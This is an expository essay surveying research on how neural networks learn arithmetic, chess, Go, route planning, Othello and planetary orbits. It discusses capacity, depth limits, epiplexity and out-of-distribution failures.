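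A digit in the middle of a long product depends on many digit-by-digit products. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of them, four from its own column and six from columns to the right that can affect it through carries.

#### Trained networks that fail and succeed

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote the answers from right to left, so the order of the digits matched the order of the carries.

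| Training method | Layers | Products fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | 2 | about 1% |
| Problems and answers only | 12 | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Extra training signal for running sums | 2 | 99% |

In the third method, the training examples at first included the intermediate calculations. Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens of these calculations at each stage until only the problem and the answer were left, so the finished network had to answer without written steps. In the fourth method, the network never saw written steps, but during training it also had to predict *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁, the running sum for each column.

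The two-layer network had enough capacity for four-digit multiplication, since the same design got 100% after a different kind of training, but ordinary training did not find the solution. The network learned the first two digits from the right and the leftmost digit almost immediately, then the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. It did not memorise the training examples either, since its accuracy on them was also about 1%.

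In the successful network, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collected the products needed for the current digit. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck because the network does not learn these links between distant digits.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range links come from writing the numbers in a single row, not from multiplication itself. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Under both explanations, the problem does not come from the number of parameters.

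Bai and colleagues add that a larger network does not help, which is true of their 12-layer network. However, they cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% after training on multiplication. This result shows that ordinary training does not always fail. The model's data and training may also have differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether size, data or training made the difference.

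#### Current language models

By 2026, some general language models could do four-digit multiplication without writing out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models ten worked examples and tested them on new problems. It also tested them with filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 100, which provide extra forward passes but contain no intermediate results.

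| Model | Four-digit multiplication | With filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The paper warns that selection effects may influence the results for the two GPT models, because the researchers could not specify how those models' answers began. Even so, the scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash make it hard to argue that four-digit multiplication is beyond transformers in general. The extra computation helped Gemini 3 Flash much more on the paper's other arithmetic task, raising its accuracy from 51.0% to 61.7%.

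A very large model has room for a complete table of four-digit products, which would take about 740 million parameters. But the models are unlikely to have memorised one, since the training text would have to contain nearly all of the roughly 100 million products. They have more likely learned a method that generalises. It is less clear whether that method is exact, because a very good approximation could also produce an average of 98.5%.

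*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest range of problems that a model solves without a mistake. The paper found that powerful models could fail on surprisingly simple examples, and an average score can easily hide these failures. It also reports that the measure captures a change from memorising to using algorithms as models improve.

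### When the advantage of arithmetic holds

Arithmetic is less affected by the problem distribution once a network has learned an exact rule that covers every length in the test. The network needs enough storage and enough steps to carry out the rule, and training has to find it. Small transformers trained only on modular addition meet these conditions. The language models in the studies by Nikankin and colleagues and by Kantamneni and Tegmark did not meet them even for short sums, although they had more than enough storage.

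How to repair a failure depends on which condition is missing. If the rule fits in the network but training hasn't found it, better data or a different training signal can be enough without a larger network, as in the experiments of Bai and colleagues. A better representation of the digits can also help, and it doesn't require a larger network either.

A short rule stops helping when the calculation becomes too long. By the school method, multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000. Faster methods exist, but they also need more work as the numbers grow. Beyond some length, a network that has to give the whole answer in one forward pass therefore cannot be exact, even though the rule is just as short.

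## Problems with short rules and solutions too slow to compute

Perfect play in chess, like the multiplication of very long numbers, has a short rule that takes too many steps for one forward pass.

### Perfect play in chess

Let *V*(*s*) be the value of position *s* for the player to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the game is over, the rules give *V*(*s*) directly. Otherwise,

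*V*(*s*) = the largest value of −*V*(*s* after *m*) over all legal moves *m*.

The minus sign is needed because the turn passes to the opponent, and whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A program that applies this formula to every move, every reply and so on will find a best move in any position. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes to write, and the search is also a short program.

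The program would never finish. In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated that a White move and a Black reply together offer about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves each has about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Many lines lead to the same position, so a program could save work by remembering the positions it has evaluated, but John Tromp estimates from random samples that there are still about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. At a billion billion positions per second, evaluating them all would take about a billion times the age of the universe.

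Storing the answers is just as infeasible. Recording whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss takes about 1.6 bits per position. A model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter would need 2 × 10⁴⁴ parameters to hold this table, compared with 10²¹ for the table of ten-digit sums.

| Way to choose a move | What it has to store | Work per move | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | A few hundred bytes of rules and a short program | About 10¹²⁰ lines of play | Yes |
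| Full table | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions | One look-up per legal move | Yes |
| The network in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess | Tens of millions of parameters | One forward pass | No |

Programmers have built partial tables by working backwards from checkmate to find the exact result of endings with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025) describes a similar example from mathematics, a program that lists every possible string of symbols and keeps those that Lean, a proof checker, accepts as theorems. The program is very short and would eventually produce every theorem that Lean can check. But almost all strings are nonsense, so it would take far too long to reach an interesting theorem.

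### What one forward pass can compute

A transformer does most of its computation in parallel. Every token can draw on many others at once, so a longer input increases the total computation but not the number of sequential steps. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* explains that depth helps with subtasks that must happen in order, while width helps with subtasks that can happen in parallel. Compensating for too little depth can require exponentially more width.

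William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) by proving that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass. Each gate in such a circuit counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the number with a threshold. A longer input may need more gates, but not more layers. The proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and that the number of digits in its internal calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This allows more precision than real networks have, because they use a fixed number of digits.

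Circuits of this type can count, sort, add and multiply, so the theorem doesn't rule out exact arithmetic on long numbers, although a particular network may be too small for the work involved. The theorem is more restrictive for problems that seem to need a long chain of dependent steps, such as solving linear equations. It implies that no transformer can solve these exactly at every size in one pass, provided that some problems solvable in polynomial time need more than a very small amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that they do, but nobody has proved it.

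Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, without relying on any unproven assumption, that the time needed to play chess perfectly on an *n* × *n* board grows exponentially with *n*. So no fixed transformer can play perfectly in one pass on boards of every size.

These theorems describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so they don't rule out a compact and fast method for perfect chess on the standard 64-square board. Nobody has found such a method or has a good reason to expect one.

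Such a method could also exist but be impossible to find in practice. *The program is still there* (2026) considers strings of *N* bits that a fast program of about √*N* bits can generate. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, for some of these strings, no polynomial-time search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of *N*/2 bits. For a string of a million bits, *N*/2 is half a million bits, although a fast program of about a thousand bits exists.

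The limit on depth applies to a single pass. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that one artificial neuron can carry out any polynomial-time computation if it writes symbols one at a time and reads them back. However, learning to do so may be infeasible if one-way functions exist.

### Shortcuts through a chain of steps

Some calculations look sequential but have exact shortcuts. Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied such shortcuts in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). An automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. A lamp with a push button is an automaton with two states. Suppose that each second someone either presses the button or doesn't. The obvious way to find out whether the lamp is on after 1,000 seconds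 is to follow it through 1,000 steps.

A faster method combines neighbouring steps. Two presses in a row leave the lamp unchanged, while a press and a pause switch it once. Each pair of inputs therefore has the same effect as a single input, and repeatedly combining pairs reduces 1,000 inputs to 500, then 250, and to one after ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for every automaton, so the number of layers a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

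For many automata, a network needs even fewer layers, and the number doesn't depend on the length of the input. For the lamp, the network can count the presses and check whether the total is odd. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the algebra of the automaton. One exists for tracking where each of four shuffled cups ends up. With five cups, there is none for a transformer of reasonable size, unless two classes of circuits that computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

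These shortcuts are exact in theory. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training could also produce shallow networks that were very accurate on sequences like those in training, but less accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with an unusual share of one symbol.

In the lamp example, suppose that each training sequence has 40 inputs, each with a one-half probability of being a press. More than 99.9% of sequences then contain between 10 and 30 presses, and about one in 12 million contains 36. The network learns which totals are odd from the totals it sees, so training does little to make it correct for 36 presses and nothing to make it correct for 50. A network that had learned the one-step rule, to switch the lamp at each press, would handle these totals as well as any others.

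The errors in this example have two causes. Training does not determine how the network behaves on totals it never includes, and a larger network would not fix that. The network can also get rare totals wrong because it has too little capacity. Its output has to alternate between odd and even, and a layer of ReLU units needs roughly one unit for each change of direction. If the layer has too few units, getting the rare totals wrong adds the least to the training loss.

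### Structure and apparent randomness

When a short rule takes too long to run and has no exact shortcut, an observer with limited compute needs something other than the rule to make predictions. Finzi and colleagues measure how much it needs with a quantity they call epiplexity.

They start from an older idea, the two-part code. To send a dataset *X* to someone, a sender can first send a program *P* that assigns probabilities to possible data, then use those probabilities to compress the data. The total cost in bits is

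|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program and E stands for the average over datasets from the same source. A longer program is worth sending if it saves more bits on the data than it adds.

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit *T* and allow only programs that finish within it. Let *P*\* be the allowed program with the smallest total description length. The epiplexity of the data, S_*T*(*X*) = |*P*\*|, is the structure that an observer with time *T* can use. The time-bounded entropy, H_*T*(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], is the part that still looks random to that observer.

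As an invented example, suppose a simple rule produces a million bits from a known starting state, and three programs are available.

| Program | Steps needed | Program length | Bits left to send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | 1 million | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| Use a library of common patterns | 100 million | 20,000 | 400,000 | 420,000 |
| Apply the exact rule | 10 billion | 300 | 0 | 300 |

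An observer limited to a billion steps does best with the library, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. The process that generated the data can be described in only 300 bits, but it takes more than a billion steps to run, so this observer needs a program more than 60 times as long. With 10 billion steps, the observer can run the process, and the epiplexity falls to 300 bits.

A network without enough time to compute the solution therefore needs more storage, which is also limited. If only 5,000 of the 20,000 bits fit, training favours the common patterns, as in the allocation formula. So a network can depend on its problem distribution even when the problems have a short rule.

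Some data contain no structure that an observer with limited time can learn. A cryptographic random number generator expands a short key into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. With unlimited time, an observer could try every key and describe the string by its key. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer, the string's time-bounded entropy is almost its full length and its epiplexity is close to a constant, so limited time does not lead the observer to learn heuristics.

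*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) uses the example of a deterministic simulator of a financial crisis. Someone who sees only the simulated prices can learn a good deal from them, but may have almost nothing left to learn after also receiving the simulator's code. By Finzi and colleagues' definition, however, the code helps only an observer with enough time to run it.

#### How Finzi and colleagues measure it

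Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate the length of the best one. Their simpler estimate adds up how far the loss on each new batch during training lies above the final loss. The total is small if the loss falls at once and then stays flat, as with a simple pattern, or if it never falls, as with noise. The total is large if the loss declines steadily for a long time. Their more rigorous method counts the bits needed to train a second network from the outputs of the first. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two rank datasets in much the same way.

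Both estimates depend on the networks and the training method, so an estimate of zero may only mean that these networks found nothing. But the definition concerns the best program available, whether or not training can reach it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) accordingly describes epiplexity as a static quantity, separate from how learning happens.

### Three rules of equal length

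Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, that all update at the same time at every step. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Every rule has the same length and every task has the same number of steps, so neither rule length nor the number of steps could explain a difference between the results.

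| Rule | Next value of a cell | Apparent randomness | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is on | As high as possible | None |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbour is on | Medium | High |

Rule 15 has a perfect shortcut. Each step moves the row one place to the right and flips every cell, and after 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the answer is the original row moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling as the networks used more computation, because the rows contain moving patterns that are partly predictable.

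In a separate experiment with eight steps instead of 48, transformers predicted rule 30's output as well as is theoretically possible, so the failure cannot be due to the rule itself. This supports the view that repeating the rule makes the problem hard. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't show at what number of steps prediction starts to fail.

### Predicting from incomplete inputs

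A predictor may also need a longer program than the generator because the predictor has less information. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a murder mystery. The writer can choose the murderer and then invent the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues.

Finzi and colleagues tested this with four steps of rule 30 on rows of 32 cells, and removed up to five cells from the starting row. With *h* cells missing, there are 2^*h* possible starting rows. The network predicts the final row one cell at a time, so it could in principle run every candidate forward and discard those that conflict with the cells it has already seen. The loss fell to the theoretical minimum of *h* bits, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with *h*. They say this is consistent with checking every candidate, although the loss alone cannot show that the networks did so.

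Five hidden cells leave 32 candidates, which a network can handle, but thirty would leave about a billion. Hiding more cells increases the computation needed for prediction but does not lengthen the generating program. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells in the range tested. It should fall again when there are many more hidden cells than a network can handle, because the output would look random.

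A second experiment used a problem whose solution took less computation. Each example was a sequence of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. The network also received the table of these probabilities, with some of the eight rows missing. It first learned to use the rows it was given, and later in training it learned to estimate the missing ones from the transitions between symbols in the sequence. Its final loss matched the best achievable by combining these two methods. Epiplexity was higher when the network needed both methods than when all the rows were present or all were missing.

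The program that generated the sequences never estimated anything, so the network had learned a method that the program did not use. The method is also fairly general, because counting how often each symbol follows another works for any table of probabilities, including tables the network never saw in training.

### Gliders instead of the rule

In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, some patterns persist. Blocks stay still, oscillators repeat, and gliders travel diagonally. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so on an empty board it moves 100 cells in 400 steps. Someone who knows this can predict its position with one division instead of applying the rule 400 times. But they have to store the different patterns, their speeds, and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer description than the rule alone.

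Finzi and colleagues use this idea to define emergence. They compare two observers, one with much less computing time than the other, on boards of increasing size. To predict a single step, both need programs of about the same length, since both can apply the rule. To predict many steps, the observer with less time needs a longer program, and the difference in length grows without limit as the board grows. They call a system that meets both conditions "epiplexity-emergent". They argue that the Game of Life should qualify because more patterns become worth knowing on larger boards, but they have not proved it.

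As evidence that such systems exist, they trained networks to predict the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps. One type of network predicted this row directly. Another wrote out 16 rows, one for every four steps, much as a language model writes a chain of thought.

With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter two-part code, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly became better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the exact rule, as in the bottom row of the invented example. Networks that wrote out only two, four or eight rows had no advantage. Writing the extra rows takes bits and time, and each prediction still had to cover many steps.

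The drop is good evidence that the best program can become shorter when more time is available. The evidence about what the direct networks had learned is weaker. Finzi and colleagues infer from the loss and the code length that the networks used gliders and their collisions, but a network could also improve by learning many messier patterns.

They expect drops like this to be rare in practice. The laws of physics may be a short program that generates much natural data, but no real observer could run it. So more computation should usually reveal more structure in text and images.

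### Whether the substitute knowledge transfers

A network without time to compute the exact rule can still learn things that hold beyond its training boards. For example, a glider with empty space around it behaves the same way on every board, including boards unlike any in training, because its behaviour follows from the rule. The network may also have learned that about a tenth of cells are usually alive, but that depends on the starting boards and may be wrong for a different collection.

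The problem distribution still determines which patterns and collisions are worth storing, so a small network could fail on a board full of a rare pattern even if everything it had stored was correct.

Epiplexity doesn't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge, because it measures a program's length in bits. Arbitrary facts that recur in the data, such as the birthdays of invented people, add to epiplexity just as reusable concepts do. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task.

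Finzi and colleagues tested transfer using chess games. Some networks read the moves of each game followed by the final position, while others read the final position first. Both versions contain the same information, but working out the moves from the final position is harder, and it gave higher epiplexity. The researchers then trained both types of network further on two new tasks. The extra structure made the networks that had read the position first clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, and by how much, but it made no difference on chess puzzles.

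In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) constructed a case in which more structure should go with worse transfer. Each sequence began with a long background of nested, repetitive patterns and ended with six tokens that could contain the information needed for a later task. One dataset had a highly regular background but included this information in only 10% of sequences. The other had a less regular background and included it in 95%. The first dataset scored higher on Li's measure of learned structure with all three random seeds, but the second led to better performance on unfamiliar backgrounds with two of the three.

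Li's distinction between total structure and structure relevant to a task is sound, and the original paper makes much the same point. The experiment is a weaker objection to epiplexity, because Li's measure of structure was essentially the lowest loss a network reached on held-out data. A low loss means little apparent randomness remains, whereas epiplexity is the amount a network had to learn to reach that loss. A very simple dataset would score well on Li's measure but have almost no epiplexity.

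Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) write in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the link between epiplexity and transfer was "largely untested" before their work. Two of them also worked on the original paper. They trained a separate language model on each of five large collections of text, such as Wikipedia and computer code, and tested the models on seven sets of general questions. Models trained on collections with higher epiplexity scored higher on average (*r* = 0.88, *p* = 0.05). This is weak evidence for the link at best, because there were only five collections and they differ in many other ways.

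Using epiplexity to choose training data was a more direct test. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the standard estimates don't naturally provide a signal for each batch that takes little compute. Su and colleagues instead forecast how the loss on each type of text would fall and gave more weight to the types expected to add the most epiplexity. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection. For models with 124 million parameters, the advantage over the existing method was 0.1 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. The benefit is therefore real but small for the larger models, and these averages don't show which of the things a model learned produced it.

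The rule 54 experiment also leaves open whether what the networks learned transfers to unusual rows. The networks trained on rows that had already evolved for 1,000 steps, which removes unusual starting patterns. Testing them on rows that rarely appear after such evolution, with the same rule and number of steps, would show how much of what they learned depended on typical rows.

Parts of one learned procedure can also differ in how well they transfer. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) taught small language models to find a set of features that was sufficient for a decision but would not be if any feature were removed. When one model was tested on decision policies it had not seen in training, the share of its sets that were sufficient was 94%, compared with 98% on the training policy, but the share with no unnecessary features fell from 92% to 48%. The model still checked whether a set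 was sufficient, which works for any number of features, but it removed features on a schedule suited to the ten in the training policy.

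## What networks learn in games, route planning and physics

Researchers can check a network's chess moves against a strong search program and its predicted planetary orbits against exact ones from a simulator. In tasks like these, they can see which problems a network gets wrong and compare them with its training problems.

### Chess without search

The strongest chess programs combine a network with search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network plays without search by training transformers to imitate the search program Stockfish 16. The training positions came from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning for every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The network learned to predict the estimate for a given position and move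 in one forward pass. To play, it chooses the legal move with the highest prediction.

The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.

| Player | Parameters | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no search | 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, no search | 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, no search | 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
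| AlphaZero with search | 27.6 million | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | – | 2711 | 99.8% |

The larger transformers did better on both training and new positions, and none of the three overfitted. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. The remaining errors therefore seem to occur because the network is too small, though longer training might also have reduced them.

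Each doubling in size from 9 million to 136 million parameters added about 60 points, and the next doubling added 40. If each further doubling added 40 to 60 points, a transformer would need somewhere between 30 billion and 300 billion parameters to match the version of Stockfish it imitates. This projection is crude, and Ruoss and colleagues consider it unclear whether size alone would close the gap.

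The number of sequential steps a network can perform also matters, separately from how much it can store. In another experiment, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers and adjusted the width to keep the number of parameters the same. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, and 32 layers brought no further gain. With 4 layers it solved only 40.5%, fewer than with 2, so individual results are probably noisy.

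A network's design also affects how well it plays. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a 240-million-parameter transformer adapted to chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, networks of this kind play better than their own at a similar size and use less computation. In one test position, the adapted network recognised a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break, and found the only move that kept the draw. An older network by the same team shows signs of look-ahead within a single pass, as a later section describes.

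#### Typical errors

Ruoss and colleagues asked strong human players to review the games of their largest chess network. In most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game its bishop took a pawn, and the opponent won the bishop by advancing another pawn one square. Captures like this are often good, but whether one works depends on the exact reply. A short search would have found the reply, but a network that judges positions by their general features can miss it.

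Two other faults would remain in a larger network trained on the same inputs and labels. The network receives only the current position as input, so it cannot detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also rates all forced wins equally, because the training data gave each of them a 100% chance of winning. In a won position it may therefore switch between a checkmate in three moves and one in five, and sometimes it never finishes the game.

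### Legal moves and good moves

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row before each game, which makes memorised openings much less useful. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 against other programs in ordinary chess, but 1539 in Chess960.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, looked more closely at what a network can still do after such a change. From the same collection of positions, they removed the 0.43% that can only arise when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the rest to name Stockfish's best move. They did not restrict the network to legal moves, so it had to learn the rules from examples.

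| Test positions | Legal move | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions of Chess960 | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Checking whether a chess move is legal takes few steps. A program has to check how the piece moves, whether anything is in the way, and whether the move exposes the player's own king. Finding the best move can take far more steps. The network learned both tasks from the same positions, but on unfamiliar boards it kept much more of its ability to make legal moves than of its ability to find the best one. On puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, all its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which cannot move out of the line of attack without exposing the king. It made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 positions with a pin.

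The last column of the table overstates the loss of skill in some rows. A starting position offers many good moves, and in Chess960 the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. Puzzles give a fairer comparison because they usually have one clearly best move. The network's move matched Stockfish's in 70.5% of familiar puzzle positions and 67.7% of unfamiliar ones. Its tactical skill evidently carried over to positions that differed from familiar ones by only a piece or two.

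The network had more difficulty with whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, where it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a related program that supports the variant. But against the people and programs on Lichess, it had almost the same rating in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on familiar openings and patterns, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position.

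These results don't show how much of the decline comes from limited capacity. The training data didn't include the unfamiliar boards, so the training loss didn't directly penalise bad play on them, whatever the network's size. Testing several sizes of network on Chess960 after identical training would help to separate the effect of capacity from the effect of the missing data.

### Ring-shaped groups in Go

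In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a program that plays far better than any human and learned mainly from games against itself.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo. This program gets KataGo to build a group in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The method worked even when KataGo's search made up to 10 million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

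Strong players rarely let an opponent capture a large ring, so few such positions arise when KataGo plays itself, and errors on them add almost nothing to its training loss. A network short of capacity could reduce its loss more by fitting other positions, but lack of capacity is not the most likely explanation here, because KataGo evaluates much harder positions correctly. Self-play may instead leave the treatment of rings undetermined. For example, a network could estimate a group's safety by following its stones and adding up the empty points beside them. On a ring, this method could count the same points twice, and self-play would seldom reveal the mistake.

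KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training new attackers. One of them won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added positions from that attacker too. Another attacker, which builds a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

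These win rates are lower than those of the original attack on an unprepared KataGo, so the extra data helped. But if KataGo had learned a general way to judge rings, a new shape should have made little difference. The paper says humans can easily handle all these shapes. An attacker is also a harsher test than a fixed set of positions, since it can keep searching until it finds a remaining weakness, even one that is rare in normal play.

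### Learned route planners

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. A short program could compare all possible tours, but 100 cities have about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ of them, too many to check. Specialised programs can still find the shortest tour on maps of this size, so researchers can measure how much longer a network's tour is.

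Researchers often train networks on artificial maps with cities scattered evenly over a square, because a computer can generate any number of them. Real cities, however, form clusters and lines. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) identifies realistic kinds of layout on which existing networks consistently had poor worst-case results, and introduces a test set of realistic maps that separates the effect of layout from the effect of size. To improve these results, the paper trains networks on maps from a second model that generates more varied layouts. Most of the improvement came in the worst cases. The allocation formula would predict this, because the new mix gives more weight to layouts that were rare in the old one.

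Changing the number of cities causes a different problem because it changes the typical distances between them. If 100 cities are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1, the average distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is about 0.05. With 10,000 cities it is about 0.005. Enlarging a map does not change which tour is shortest, but a network that has learned to treat 0.05 as a typical distance between neighbours will apply the wrong scale to the larger problem.

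*RsGCN* (2025) removes this difference before the map reaches the network. It gives every city the same number of neighbours and rescales the distances between them to a standard size. After three training passes through a mixture of maps with up to 100 cities, the solver worked on maps with 10,000 cities without further training. Its network had fewer parameters than any competing network in the comparison, so greater capacity cannot explain its success. The complete solver also includes a procedure for improving tours, which accounts for part of that success.

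In *GELD*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained their solver on maps of different sizes, in two stages, and ran it on a map with 744,710 cities. Running at that size does not by itself show that the solver finds a nearly optimal tour.

*Evolving Neural Solvers for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) tests solvers that balance two objectives, such as minimising distance and time. Its solvers trained on maps of 100 evenly scattered cities. On the paper's measure of quality, they came within 0.22% of the best learned method with 200 cities, and within 0.2% on maps with both more cities and a different layout. However, these figures compare learned methods with one another, so the gaps could be small even if all the methods got worse on the new maps.

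### Street maps and game boards

A network can also give plausible directions without having learned a consistent map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, an earlier paper led by Keyon Vafa, describes transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their answers implied an incorrect street map.

One test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses two routes that end in the same place. Any directions possible after one route must also be possible after the other. A model trained on random walks through city streets scored 100% when tested on only the next turn, but 50% when tested on longer continuations. Such errors are hard to notice in ordinary use because each turn looks reasonable by itself.

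The same paper compares two networks that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, one from artificially generated games and the other from championship games. When the researchers replaced some of each network's chosen moves with other legal ones, the first network still produced almost perfect games, while the second failed immediately. Championship players avoid most bad moves, so their games cover a narrow range of positions. But the artificial collection was also far larger, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

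Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Othello in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to study what a network retains after learning to predict the next move. For every type of network they tried, the top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. They then trained one network further to predict the current board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but in many cases they had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The network had kept enough information to determine the legal next moves but had lost details that did not affect them.

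The loss was only partial. A transformer trained to identify which player had more pieces reached 95.6% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75.4% if it had not. Much of what it had learned about the board was therefore available for the new task.

Limited capacity is unlikely to explain these results, since networks had similar trouble with a much simpler problem, in which a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves, then gave them small new tasks whose answers depended only on the marker's position. Two sequences of moves that end at the same position should therefore get the same answer. A 12-layer transformer always predicted legal moves, but it scored only 0.48 for this consistency, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

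### Planetary orbits

Newton's law of gravitation is a hard case for an explanation based on capacity, because it is short and quick to apply. The force between two bodies is

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For a planet at position **r** relative to a star of mass *M*, it gives an approximate forecast over a short time Δ*t*:

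next position ≈ 2**r** − previous position − *GM* Δ*t*² **r** / |**r**|³.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next positions. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

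Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict forces. Given the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was close to Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the program was applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses, it found the correct formula every time. They conclude that the network had learned separate heuristics for different tasks.

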